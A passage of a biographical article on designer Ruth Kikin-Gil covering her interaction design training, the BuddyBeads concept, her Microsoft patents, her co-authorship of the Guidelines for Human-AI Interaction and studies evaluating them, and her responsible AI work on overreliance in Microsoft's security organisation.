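# Ruth Kikin-Gil: design career and responsible AI work at Microsoft

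## Design training and product work before responsible AI

Ruth Kikin-Gil is a designer who leads responsible AI work in Microsoft's security organisation. Microsoft (2019) credits her and twelve others with writing *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a set of 18 recommendations for designing AI products. Her work matters to AI design because she has both written general advice and helped product teams act on it.

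Kikin-Gil trained in interaction design and worked at Microsoft for about a decade before responsible AI became her job. Interaction design is the design of how people and a product act on and respond to each other, such as what happens when someone presses a button and how they can tell it worked. User experience, or UX, is everything a person encounters and feels when using a product, and also the job of designing it. A delete button that gives no warning is a fault in the interaction design, and the lost file, unhelpful help page and call to customer support that follow are all part of the user experience. Responsible AI is the practice of finding and reducing the harms an AI product may cause, before and after release.

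### From Bezalel to Ivrea

Kikin-Gil is an alumna of the Bezalel Academy of Art and Design in Jerusalem and holds a degree from the Interaction Design Institute Ivrea in Italy. Both facts appear in *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, a speaker biography from the Institute of Design in Chicago, which doesn't include dates or her subject at Bezalel. She very probably attended Bezalel first, since her Ivrea degree was a master's.

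Kikin-Gil's early jobs are just as hard to date. In her biography in *Humanity-centered design*, a conference talk from February 2018, she said she had co-founded a Tel Aviv agency that designed digital products, worked as a startup's corporate art director, worked for the phone maker Nokia in Helsinki, and freelanced in London. She didn't name the agency or the startup, and she may not have listed the jobs in chronological order.

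Her Ivrea thesis is from 2005, so a two-year course would have begun in about 2003. In February 2018 she counted nine years at Microsoft, so she joined around 2009. The agency, the startup, Nokia and London must therefore fall either before Ivrea or in the roughly four years after it, but it is unclear from her biographies which. Women Talk Design's *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, an undated speaker directory profile, has the same list, except that it gives ten years at Microsoft.

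Deschamps-Sonsino, a student in the Ivrea school's last cohort, describes the school in *About IDII*. It offered a two-year master's programme in English between 2001 and 2006, usually to fewer than 20 students at a time. They came from several countries, disciplines and age groups, and the school gave them bursaries and housing. Companies paid to set them two-week design briefs. The subjects included creative coding, service design and physical computing (building objects that use small electronics to sense and respond to people), all of which were only just becoming industries.

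The school's best-known legacy is Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board for people who are not engineers. According to Deschamps-Sonsino, students at the school tried out the first batch in 2006, and the board built on an earlier student project called Wiring. The school had moved from Ivrea to Milan in autumn 2005, after its main sponsor, Telecom Italia, cut its funding, so Kikin-Gil's thesis dates from the school's last year in Ivrea. When she published it, she thanked Massimo Banzi, one of Arduino's creators, among others.

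### BuddyBeads

The thesis, *Mediating social relationship through mobile communication within groups of teenage girls*, led to a design for electronic jewellery called BuddyBeads. In the journal article that followed, *BuddyBeads*, Kikin-Gil (2006) argued that teenagers had built much of their social life around the mobile phone, yet nobody had designed it to support their need for emotional communication and group identity. Her references include research on teenagers and phones and a book on theories of adolescence, so the argument drew on psychology as much as on technology.

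*BuddyBeads (by KiKin-Gil, 2006)*, a UX-Relatedness blog entry, gives the clearest account of how the beads were meant to work. It cites her two-page paper for MobileHCI, a conference on mobile devices. The girls in a group first decide together what each bead will mean, for example "I'm talking to a cool guy". Each girl then wears a piece of jewelry, such as a bracelet, with the same bead shapes.

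To send a message, a girl presses the bead that stands for it, and the bracelet turns her pattern of presses into a sequence of vibrations. The bead of the same shape then glows and vibrates on each friend's bracelet. The friend recognizes the agreed message from the lit bead and senses some of the mood behind it from the rhythm. For example, a few quick taps could give the same message a different tone from one long squeeze.

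The girls decide what each signal means. The electronics only carry a shape and a rhythm from one wrist to another, so the bracelet doesn't have to recognise emotions. Another group could give identical beads entirely different meanings, and a parent or teacher who noticed the glow would learn only that a message had arrived. The vocabulary is small, however, because a girl can send only what her group thought of in advance. If a friend misreads the rhythm, the sender will need a phone to explain.

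Gizmodo's *Wireless Friendship Beads for Kids*, a short, joking press notice, describes how two girls who fall out can each take the other's bead off their bracelet and keep it as a memory of the friendship. If they make up a few weeks later, the bead goes back on. In UX-Relatedness, however, a bead stands for a message rather than a person. Perhaps the design had both kinds, or perhaps one of the summaries simplified it. Either way, the removable bead shows that Kikin-Gil was thinking about how a group changes over time as well as how it communicates.

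It is unclear how much of this was built. Gizmodo described her as designing the beads "in concept". The design researcher Nicolas Nova, in a March 2005 blog post with the same title as the thesis, liked the project and asked to see the results of the user testing. He wanted to know how private codes arise in a group, what they consist of and how people use them. He also wondered how outsiders would interpret the exchanges, since some would not notice any communication. Nova seems to have assumed that there was a user test, but the abstract of Kikin-Gil's article describes the beads' purpose and how they work without reporting one.

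More than a year after Nova's post, the project's status had not changed. In *Telebeads*, a paper for a June 2006 conference on design for children, Labrune and Mackay reviewed earlier work on digital jewellery and found that few projects had explored it as a way to communicate. They named BuddyBeads as one that had, and added that it "is still a concept prototype". This is the most reliable statement of what she had made, since Labrune and Mackay were working on nearly the same problem and had reason to check.

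Labrune and Mackay's own project also gives some indirect evidence about Kikin-Gil's. A 14-year-old girl they worked with and her friend had made bracelets for each other and wore them as a sign of friendship, so at least one teenager was already using jewellery in the way Kikin-Gil had assumed. The girl wanted lights and changing colours for some messages but vibration for those that nobody else should notice, and the researchers turned this into a distinction between intimate and public signals.

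UX-Relatedness describes BuddyBeads as glowing and vibrating together, so people around a girl might see when she received a message. Nova had asked a similar question about outsiders, and a trial with a real group would have quickly revealed the problem. The evidence from one girl in a French laboratory is thin. It supports the project's premise but gives little indication of whether a whole group would agree on a code and keep using it.

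The technology of the time may explain why BuddyBeads stayed a concept. Labrune and Mackay built a working device, a plastic ring with a light in it, but had to wire it to a battery pack and a Bluetooth headset. They judged it too bulky for actual use and said a product would need miniaturisation beyond the scope of their research. A bracelet with several beads, each able to sense a press, glow and vibrate, would have been even harder to build.

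The BuddyBeads article appeared in an issue of the journal *Personal and Ubiquitous Computing* made up of papers from a conference on appliance design. Thomas introduced the issue in *Special issue of personal and ubiquitous computing*. Kikin-Gil's second article in the issue, "Affective is effective", discusses how information appliances, which are devices built for one purpose, can mediate relationships within a community and make a person more effective socially. BuddyBeads are an example of this idea. The contents list held by KB, the Dutch national library, also includes a paper on tangible interfaces for learning by Erez Kikin-Gil, whose publications and patents are separate from hers.

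### Product design at Microsoft

Kikin-Gil joined Microsoft around 2009. According to TEALEAVES's *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, a biography for a series of online design events, she worked there in an innovation lab, then on a strategy team, then on the design of future experiences for Office, and then on responsible AI. ConveyUX's *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, another speaker biography, calls the lab an incubation lab and says she created future scenarios there. She was still working on Office in February 2018. Neither biography names a product or feature she designed, or gives the years she changed teams.

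Patent applications describe in detail the problems Kikin-Gil was working on. They show what a team thought worth protecting, but not whether Microsoft released the feature or which inventor had which idea.

The earliest of the three considered here, Microsoft's *Hash tag management in a microblogging infrastructure* (2012), names Kikin-Gil first among five inventors. On microblogging services such as Twitter, users post very short messages to a shared feed and mark the topic of a message with a hashtag. The inventors complained that a person interested in a topic had to keep searching for it or read every message.

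Their remedy was to let people follow a hashtag much as they would follow a person. Every message containing a followed tag appears in the user's personal feed. Each tag also has a permanent page that collects all the messages and conversations about the topic. The page can show the tag's followers, its most frequent users in a given period, a description and related tags. Users can mute a tag to keep its messages out of their feed.

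The tag page is perhaps the most interesting part, given her thesis. A hashtag is a code that a group invents and agrees on by using it, and the page adds a description of the code and a list of the people who share it. Unlike BuddyBeads, which kept such a code secret within a circle of friends, the hashtag system makes it public so that newcomers can find the topic and catch up.

By 2016 she was working on a much more practical problem, the small screen of a phone. According to the patent text for the contextual command bar, available through the patent database Trea, programs such as word processors keep their commands in a large palette with several tabs. A phone has no room for the palette, so it stays closed by default, and it does not appear together with the keyboard. Someone who is typing and wants to highlight a word has to dismiss the keyboard, open the palette, choose the right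 tab, scroll down to the command, and then bring the keyboard back to continue typing.

The invention replaces all this with a strip of likely commands, which the software selects in stages:

1. It determines whether the person is writing or only reading. The evidence can be a burst of typing, a setting such as presentation mode, or the phone's motion sensor, since someone who is walking is probably not editing a document. If the person is reading, the bar stays hidden and the content keeps the whole screen.
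2. If the person is writing, the software waits for a trigger, such as the selection of a word or an image.
3. It identifies the context: which kind of program is open, what kind of item the person has selected, and what the person has been doing recently or has usually done at this point.
4. It picks the commands that the person is most likely to want, either from a fixed table or by calculation at the time, and shows them in a bar that scrolls sideways.

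When someone selects a table in a document, for example, the bar offers commands to insert, delete, clear, change the style and undo. These can come from different tabs of the full palette. An item at the edge of the bar indicates that there are more commands to the right. A few commands stay in place whatever the context, and one of them can be a link to the entire palette. The software will sometimes choose the wrong commands, and this link lets the user reach the right ones with one extra tap.

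The European Patent Office's *Contextual Command Bar* (2018) dates the first US filing for the idea to February 2016 and gives the number of the US patent, granted in December 2019. *Ruth Kikin-Gil*, a page on the commercial inventor index Patent Leaderboard, lists her and five co-inventors under that number.

A third invention, from the same months, deals with reusing old text in new documents. *Automated Repeated Content Presentation* (Masson, Desai and colleagues, 2017) lists Kikin-Gil among its five inventors. It first describes the usual method, in which a person opens an old file, finds the paragraph, and copies and pastes it. This is slow, the person has to remember which file to open, and the paragraph may be out of date because somebody improved it in a later document.

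Their system first indexes the blocks that recur in old documents. A block can be a sentence, a slide, a chart or a video. To filter out noise, the system indexes only blocks that appear in a minimum number of documents and meet a minimum length. A minimum of eight words, for example, excludes common words like "the". The index also stores a trigger for each block, which can be the text that came just before it in the old documents. As the person types, the system compares the latest words with the triggers. When they match, it shows small previews of the blocks that usually come next. Pointing at a preview can display the block in faint "ghosted" form in the document, and the system inserts it only if the person selects it.

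If several blocks match, the system can order them by how exact the match is, how often each block occurs, or how recent its source is, depending on the user's preference. Ordering by date helps with the outdated paragraph that the inventors complained of. Ordering by frequency could make the problem worse, because an old paragraph pasted into forty documents would outrank a corrected version that so far appears in only two.

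The old documents can also belong to colleagues. Masson and colleagues give the example of physical therapists in one practice who reuse each other's exercise instructions for patients. The system can also search for colleagues' files automatically, then either ask the user to accept the sharing or share them without asking. This is fairly harmless for exercise sheets, but in a larger organisation, automatic sharing could show an employee sentences from a colleague's file that they were never meant to see. The application lets users choose which folders the system draws on and exclude drafts.

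Unlike the hashtag system, the command bar and the repeated-content tool act on a prediction of what a person wants next, and the prediction can be wrong. The inventors limited the harm of a wrong prediction by having the software offer suggestions that the person can pick from or ignore without effort. Three years later, the guidelines dealt with this kind of situation for AI products in general. Kikin-Gil had worked on the problem as ordinary product design before she helped write about it as a question of AI, though this doesn't show that the patents led to the guidelines.

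Patent Leaderboard lists other grants in her name, and their titles suggest that the Office work was broad. They include a 2016 patent on rearranging page elements by touch, a 2018 patent on "collaboration cards" for people working on a shared document, and a 2019 patent on a set of communication tools inside a document editor. The collaboration cards patent lists thirteen other inventors, so her name on a patent doesn't mean she designed it alone.

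### Teaching and the Interaction conference

By February 2018, Kikin-Gil was lecturing in the Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle alongside her product work. Biographies from TEALEAVES, ConveyUX and the Institute of Design also mention her teaching at the university, but do not include her courses or start date.

She also helped run Interaction, one of her profession's main conferences, which is held by the Interaction Design Association (IxDA). She spoke there in February 2018 about how designers could use AI in the different phases of their work. IxDA's *Our team for Interaction 19* lists her and Lada Gorlenko as programming co-directors, in charge of the programme for the following year's conference in Seattle.

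IxDA Seattle, the local chapter that hosted the conference in February 2019, counts eight keynote speakers, almost 90 talks and about a dozen workshops in its review, *Interaction19*. The theme was "Design in the Wild". The reviewers found that the conference converged on inclusive design, the effort to make products work for people whom designers tend to overlook, and that some speakers came to it through ethics.

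## The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction and her part in them

In May 2019, three months after the Seattle conference, Kikin-Gil and her co-authors published the guidelines at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) argued that AI features can break rules that interface designers had relied on for decades.

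One of these rules is consistency, which means that the same action should produce the same result, but with AI it often doesn't. A camera feature may work in daylight and fail in the evening, an autocomplete tool may suggest different words after an update, and two people who type the same search may get different results because the search engine has adapted to each of them.

Another rule is to prevent errors. In ordinary software, a designer can do this by greying out a button that would fail. Designers of AI products cannot block wrong guesses this way because nobody knows in advance which guesses will be wrong, so they have to plan for what happens after a mistake. They also have to plan for a product that may behave differently next month.

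### How the team made the guidelines

The team began with 168 pieces of advice from academic papers, public articles and industry guidance, including Microsoft's own. Three members sorted them into 35 groups of similar ideas. The team then cut the list to 20 by removing ideas that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), applied to only one kind of product (telling users that a bot isn't human), or weren't specific to AI.

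Team members next tested the guidelines on real products, such as email filters and photo organisers. They adapted heuristic evaluation, an inexpensive method in which experts check an interface against a list of rules instead of watching people use it. Each person spent an hour looking for places where a product followed or broke each guideline.

Two guidelines about handing control to a person turned up so rarely that the team folded them into a broader one about what a system should do when unsure. The team also dropped the advice to be especially conservative at the beginning, because nobody could tell from an interface whether a product followed it. It split guidelines that contained "and" so designers could check one thing at a time.

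| Stage | People | Products | Guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and merging | 3 team members sorted the advice | A sample of AI products, number not given | 168 candidates cut to 20 |
| Internal evaluation | 11 team members | 13 products or features | 20 cut to 18 |
| Study with practitioners | 49 | 20 | 18 tested, 9 then reworded |
| Expert review | 11 | None | 9 new wordings compared with the old |

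The 49 practitioners, mainly researchers, designers and design interns, tested popular products in ten categories, including navigation apps, music recommenders and voice assistants. After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses were left: 313 examples of a product following a guideline, 277 of a product breaking one, 89 in between, and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply.

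Testers found examples of nearly every guideline in every category, which is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many products. The near-even split between examples of following and breaking the guidelines is harder to interpret, since the instructions asked for both. The study didn't measure whether products that followed the guidelines were better.

Explanations were a common weak point. One tester complained that a navigation app always called its suggested route the "best" without giving the criteria. Testers found the two guidelines on social norms and bias the least clear and disagreed about them. One saw no social bias in a voice assistant, while another tester of the same product objected that its default female voice reinforced the stereotype of a female secretary. A team that checks its own product for bias may therefore miss what its members don't notice in daily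 life.

The eleven experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine revised guidelines, but five of them still had trouble telling the first two guidelines apart. All eleven worked at the same large company, and the team had recruited the 49 practitioners through that company's mailing lists. Amershi and colleagues replied that company values were unlikely to affect judgements of clarity, and that 11 of the 49 were interns from various universities. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it is weaker for social norms, where a wider range of testers might have found different problems.

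### The 18 guidelines in use

The guidelines fall into four phases of use. The names below are the official ones, with a plain explanation of each.

| Phase | Guideline | In practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Show people which tasks it handles |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell people how often to expect mistakes |
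| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a suitable moment |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Fit the display to the current task and place |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Use a manner that suits the person's culture |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Make the AI easy to call up when it fails to appear |
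| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Make unwanted help easy to ignore |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | Make wrong results easy to edit or undo |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Offer a choice, or do less, when unsure |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give access to an explanation |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Let people refer back to what they just did |
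| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Personalise from people's actions |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Avoid disruptive changes |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let people rate individual results |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how a choice will affect later results |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the AI monitors and does |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or updated abilities |

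Suppose an assistant drafts replies to email. A customer asks to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday, and the assistant drafts "Thursday is fine". Four of the guidelines would shape what the person sees:

- Under Guideline 2, a note beside the draft warns that the assistant sometimes gets dates and commitments wrong.
- Under Guideline 10, the assistant offers two drafts if it can't find out whether Thursday is free. One accepts the change and the other asks for time to check.
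- Under Guideline 9, the draft opens as ordinary text, so the person can fix a wrong date in a few seconds before sending it.
- Under Guideline 11, a line explains that the draft relies on the person's calendar. The person can then see that the assistant never checked the delivery van's schedule.

Microsoft warned against treating the list as a checklist in its announcement of the work, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, because designers will have to trade some guidelines off against others. With the email assistant, for example, a second draft makes a wrong promise less likely but gives the person more to read. For a one-line reply, reading both drafts could take longer than writing the email without the assistant.

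### Kikin-Gil's part and her collaborators

Kikin-Gil's co-authors, in alphabetical order, are Saleema Amershi, Paul Bennett, Penny Collisson, Adam Fourney, Eric Horvitz, Kori Inkpen, Shamsi Iqbal, Besmira Nushi, Jina Suh, Jaime Teevan, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Dan Weld. The paper does not list individual contributions. Eleven team members took part in the internal evaluation, and it is unclear whether Kikin-Gil was one of them.

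Amershi was the lead researcher. Vorvoreanu, then a senior program manager, explained in the announcement why the team had replaced broad principles with guidelines that designers can observe in an interface. According to her Microsoft profile, she had earlier created one of the first undergraduate programmes in user experience design, at Purdue University. Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles in Horvitz's well-known 1999 paper on how people and software can share the initiative. Weld was a University of Washington professor visiting Microsoft Research. Collisson was a user research manager working on AI in Office, according to a post about using the guidelines that Collisson wrote with Vorvoreanu and Amershi.

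Kikin-Gil may have been the only practising product designer among the paper's thirteen authors. Microsoft's project page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), lists job titles for ten of them, and hers, "Senior Designer", is the only designer's title. Most of the others are researchers or research managers. The page describes the project as a collaboration between Microsoft Research, Office and Aether, and Kikin-Gil was designing for Office at the time.

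Kikin-Gil's own account of her part is modest. In *Better together*, the description of a conference talk, Kikin-Gil (2020) wrote that "we, a group of designers and researchers" had run into the same questions while designing AI products. She credited the work to an Aether committee on which she served. She put the number of source recommendations at over 200, but the paper's figure of 168 is more reliable because the paper explains how the team counted and sorted them.

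Others have given her more credit than she claimed. Designative's *Guidelines for Designing Human-AI Interactions* (2020) reposted the talk description but, without new evidence, changed "we" to her name, so she seems to have reviewed 20 years of literature and written the guidelines alone. Her ConveyUX biography accurately calls her a "co-author".

Her work after publication is easier to trace, because she taught other designers how to use the guidelines. Pedro (2021), in *Microsoft created guidelines for ethical AI. Here's why you should use them*, reported on a talk in which Kikin-Gil described how Microsoft audited its products. A product team first learned and practised the guidelines, then held a "bug bash", in which everyone tries to break the product and files the faults they find. In a bug bash, teams usually report crashes and broken buttons, but in this version they could also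 file a recommendation with no explanation as a bug.

Aether, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research, is an internal body that Microsoft says advises the company's leadership. It has working groups on particular topics, and Amershi co-chaired the one on human-AI interaction and collaboration, the committee that Kikin-Gil credited. Kikin-Gil sat on several of these groups alongside her design job in Office. She seems to have become involved on her own initiative. In *Humans + AI + Design with Ruth Kikin-Gil*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Design Thinking 101, she talked about looking for colleagues who worked with AI. The episode's listed topics also include "creating her own dream job".

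Ethics & Society was a different organisation at Microsoft. One of its product managers, Sharon Lo, met teams months into a project and asked them to brainstorm how their technology could harm people (*The Ethics Team*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2020). Lo's work was similar to Kikin-Gil's, but Kikin-Gil's biographies from the Institute of Design, TEALEAVES, ConveyUX and Design Thinking 101 do not mention a post in Ethics & Society. Kikin-Gil may have worked with its members, but there is no documentary evidence that she was one of them.

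The guidelines later became part of the HAX (Human-AI eXperience) Toolkit, Microsoft's public set of tools for designing AI products. On the toolkit's page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Microsoft advises teams to study the examples in a design library and then use a workbook to decide which guidelines to apply. The toolkit also has design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems, and a playbook that generates likely failures for a team to test. The makers of the email assistant could use the workbook to decide that false promises are their biggest risk, use a pattern for offering several drafts, and plan tests with ambiguous requests using the playbook.

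Microsoft launched the toolkit on 19 July, probably in 2021, since Pedro mentioned it in August of that year. Pedro wrote that Kikin-Gil had helped to develop it, but it is unclear which parts she worked on. Amershi and Vorvoreanu presented the launch webinar.

### Whether following the guidelines improves a product

The best evidence comes from *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), by Tianyi Li of Purdue University with Vorvoreanu, Derek DeBellis and Amershi of Microsoft. They ran one factorial survey for each guideline. In a factorial survey, people read short stories in which the researchers vary a few details, then answer questions about them.

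Each participant read about two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. For example, for Guideline 1, one presentation-coaching product listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other just offered to improve the person's style. Some participants read that the AI worked well most of the time, and others read that it worked well only sometimes.

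Two of the 18 surveys failed. In the one for Guideline 2, the product that followed the guideline offered designs "you might like" and the other offered designs "you will like". More than a third of the participants couldn't tell the two apart. This casts doubt on the original paper's example of a product following Guideline 2, a music service that wrote "we think you'll like". Ordinary users may not read such a phrase as a warning about mistakes.

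In the 16 surveys that worked, 904 of 1,043 participants (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share was 98% for explanations (Guideline 11) but only 61% for contextually relevant information (Guideline 4). The story for Guideline 4 was about a document editor that explained acronyms. Many people preferred a standard dictionary list to definitions chosen for their workplace, because they wanted to see every option, didn't trust the software to choose, or worried about what it had read to find those definitions. Participants also raised privacy worries about Guidelines 3 and 12, which also depend on watching what people do.

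Participants trusted the product more when they learned that an explanation was available, even though they didn't learn what it contained. Li and colleagues warned that this could lead people to trust a system too much. For example, a "Why this draft?" link could make people trust an email assistant more even if the explanation it led to was useless.

The 87% is encouraging but probably overstates how well the guidelines work. Some of the comparisons heavily favored the product that followed the guideline. In the survey for Guideline 7, one product had a button for requesting design ideas and the other didn't, and 97% chose the one with the button. Two of the four researchers had also helped write the guidelines. Participants only read about the products, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that reading a sentence about mistakes doesn't reproduce the frustration of living with them. They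 had considered redesigning real products and comparing the versions, which would be much stronger evidence, but judged it too expensive for AI systems.

In the talk that Pedro reported, Kikin-Gil made a stronger claim, that features following the guidelines "consistently performed better in metrics connected to successful products". Pedro's description of the research closely matches these surveys. If she meant them, "consistently" is too strong, because they measured opinions of imaginary products and showed no meaningful effect for Guideline 4 on any measure, including trust and feeling in control.

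### Generative AI and agents

The 2019 team tested features such as step counters and shopping recommendations. Companies have since released chatbots that write at length and AI agents that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that the guidelines mainly suit small, separate tasks and don't fully cover the problems agents raise, such as control that passes back and forth between person and machine, memory that lasts across sessions, and use by people in emotional distress.

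Guideline 9 works well while the email assistant only writes drafts, because the person can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it. If the assistant can also send the reply, rebook the van and change the invoice, then by the time the person notices a wrong date, the customer has a written promise and the van has a new route. The person therefore needs to decide beforehand which of these steps the assistant can take alone.

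The 2019 team considered some of this advice but set it aside. It folded two guidelines into Guideline 10, one of which was about telling users when to take control. It also left out Horvitz's principle that software should weigh the costs and benefits of acting, because that weighing happens in the underlying model and a designer can't check it by looking at a screen. These choices made sense for a list that designers could apply by inspection, but they left a gap where agents can do the most damage.

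There are good replies to the objection. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that new capabilities might call for more guidelines, so the list was never meant to be final. Zhu and colleagues themselves argued that guidance about interaction lasts because it depends more on the relationship between person and machine than on how the machine works. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026), a paper on chat interfaces, calls the guidelines "widely used" and cites research in which language models often settled on an assumption early in a conversation and failed to recover. This supports Guideline 10, since a clarifying question at the start takes less time than ten turns built on a wrong guess.

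Zhu and colleagues built on the guidelines by reviewing 106 papers published since 2019 and deriving 14 principles for agents, which they arranged in the same four phases. Some principles, such as setting accurate expectations at the start, closely resemble the older guidelines. Others are largely new, including negotiating who is in control, preventing unhealthy dependency, and choosing how human an agent should seem based on its task.

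Three evaluators then applied the principles to nine agents, spending about an hour and a half on each. They scored each principle from -2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at 1.14, and the companion service Character.ai the lowest, at -0.36. The agents did worst on preventing dependency, which averaged -1.22. None of the 18 guidelines from 2019 deals with dependency directly, so a team could follow them all and still build a companion that lonely users come to depend on.

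The evaluation was small, and the researchers revised unclear principles as they went, so the exact scores don't mean much. It also tested the new principles, not the 2019 guidelines. To find out how much the older list misses, someone would have to apply both lists to the same agents and compare the results with the problems users report.

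## Responsible AI work in Microsoft's security organisation

While Kikin-Gil was teaching other designers to use the guidelines, she moved from Office into responsible AI and then took that work into the security organisation, which makes Microsoft's products for detecting and stopping attacks.

### From Office to security

Kikin-Gil was still a senior designer in 2019. By 2023 she was in Microsoft's security organisation, and Design Thinking 101 introduced her that year as the leader of the organisation's responsible AI practices.

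She probably moved earlier. An undated TEALEAVES biography describes her as driving responsible AI in the "Security and Compliance organization", and the same page lists events from August 2020 and the 2021 SXSW festival. If TEALEAVES wrote the biography for either event, she had moved by spring 2021. However, uxWaterloo's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility with Ruth Kikin-Gil* (2021), a notice for a talk that July, has almost the same wording without the line about security. The organisers may have shortened the biography, or TEALEAVES may have updated its page later. She most likely moved in 2020 or 2021, but 2022 is possible.

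Institute of Design's *Season 3 of Design Observer Podcast Features ID's Shapeshift Summit* (2025) still described her as a "Responsible AI Strategist" on 10 September 2025. The latest dated evidence of her role is Institute of Design's podcast episode *Design As Fast* (2025), published on 30 September but recorded in May, which introduced her as the leader of responsible AI practices in the security organisation. It is unclear whether she still held the job in 2026.

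| Date | Title | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Responsible AI + design strategist | uxWaterloo |
| August 2021 | Responsible AI strategist and senior UX designer | Pedro |
| Undated | Responsible AI Strategist, Principal UX Designer | ConveyUX |
| May 2025 | Responsible AI Strategist | Institute of Design |
| September 2025 | Responsible AI Strategist | Institute of Design |

"Principal" ranks above "senior" at Microsoft, so the ConveyUX page is probably later than August 2021 and reflects a promotion.

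### What the job involves

Kikin-Gil described her work in a podcast interview at the Shapeshift Summit, a conference on responsible AI held in Chicago in May 2025. In the interview, published by the Institute of Design, she said that every Microsoft division has its own responsible AI programme, with "champs" who make sure products go through the right processes.

She gave more detail on a panel the day before, which appears in Design Observer's *Design Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025). Microsoft extensively reviews every AI product or feature before release, based on six principles that include accountability, transparency and privacy. Teams also carry out an impact assessment to try to work out beforehand what could go wrong and whom it could harm. They keep measuring after release because some problems only appear once customers use the product.

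As an additional check in the security organisation, Kikin-Gil and her colleagues review every feature before release against five main points. They condensed these from the 18 guidelines because "18 is sometimes a lot to remember". She didn't name the five points, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has published them. Earlier in the panel, she had listed some questions for designers, such as whether a product sets the right expectations, collects useful feedback and leaves people able to make their own decisions. These questions may resemble the five points, but she did not present them as such.

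A short list is easier to apply to every feature, and reviewers are more likely to finish it. Its drawbacks depend on which guidelines the team left out. Guideline 18, for example, is to announce changes to the AI. If the five don't include it, an update could change which events a security tool omits from its summaries, and people who had learned the old version's weaknesses would not know to look for new ones.

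Kikin-Gil told the Institute of Design that she sees her role as changing culture, and that her ultimate goal is to make her job unnecessary. Product teams would then routinely consider harm in their work, without a specialist to remind them.

Two of her other activities could help with this. She is on the programme committee of Microsoft's internal Machine Learning and Data Sciences conference (MLADS), which gives her some say in what the company's AI specialists hear about. She also leads a programme of women's mentoring circles in security, according to the Institute of Design. Mentoring circles are usually small groups whose members meet regularly to advise each other. Her biographies do not give the programme's size or start date, or list the conference sessions she helped choose.

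### Why she treats the user experience as a safeguard

Kikin-Gil wants Microsoft to recognise design as a way to reduce harms that engineers can't remove by fixing the algorithm. She pointed out that a finished product usually contains several models that pass information and actions to one another, with the user experience on top. Testing each model separately can miss faults in how the models work together, so she looks for harms in the whole product.

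The remedies can also come from several places, including the model, the engineering, the interface, the way the company describes the product, and the legal terms. On the panel she called this a layered approach and acknowledged that problems still get through even with six or seven layers.

The interface matters most when the model is nearly always right. Kikin-Gil warned that as AI improves, the remaining error may be "the 1% that is incorrect", which could do serious damage. People may also set aside their own expertise because they assume the AI has detected something they can't. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

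Suppose an AI tool summarises security alerts for an analyst, and 99 summaries in 100 are right. For one alert about a company account, the logs show five failed login attempts followed by a successful one, but the summary includes only the failures. The analyst concludes that the attack failed and closes the alert, although the attacker is already inside the network.

If the analyst's team handles 1,000 alerts a month, about ten summaries will be wrong. Checking a summary against the logs might take five minutes, so checking them all would take 83 hours. Few teams would do that for a tool that is almost always right. Halving the error rate would still leave five bad summaries a month, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 995. A better interface could link each sentence to the log entry behind it, or warn that the summary covers only five of six login attempts.

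*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners in security operations centres, also identifies overreliance on language models as a central concern. These centres monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, and their analysts already receive so many false alarms that they can overlook real attacks. This makes a quick summary from a language model useful but also dangerous.

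Real summaries may also be less accurate than the 99% in the example. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by the AI alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors, but using the AI to help write them could save analysts effort and make the summaries read better.

One could reasonably object to calling the analyst's mistake overreliance. If a tired person working alone would misread three alerts in 100, trusting a tool that misreads one seems sensible, even when the tool turns out to be wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, discusses a distinction by Fok and Weld that addresses this objection. Reliance can be outcome-graded, based on whether the person accepted a wrong answer, or strategy-graded, based on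 whether the person could have expected the AI to do better than they would.

The analyst did nothing wrong by the second test. But accuracy alone is a poor guide in security, because one missed break-in can do far more harm than many needless checks. With a good interface, the analyst can accept most summaries quickly and spend their time on the doubtful ones, instead of having to trust or ignore them all.

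### The overreliance framework

On the panel, Kikin-Gil mentioned a new framework for preventing overreliance that Microsoft uses and shares with others. This is almost certainly Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a step-by-step guide for product teams.

Kikin-Gil co-wrote the *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, which Microsoft issued as a technical report in spring 2025 (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025). A later version of the report's page adds Shipi Dhanorkar. The guide's acknowledgments list these four as lead contributors, along with Amy Heger and Kathleen Walker, but don't specify what each person did.

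The framework is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a database or web search results. The alert tool qualifies because it summarises logs. Product managers, engineers and UX researchers begin by assessing three risk factors:

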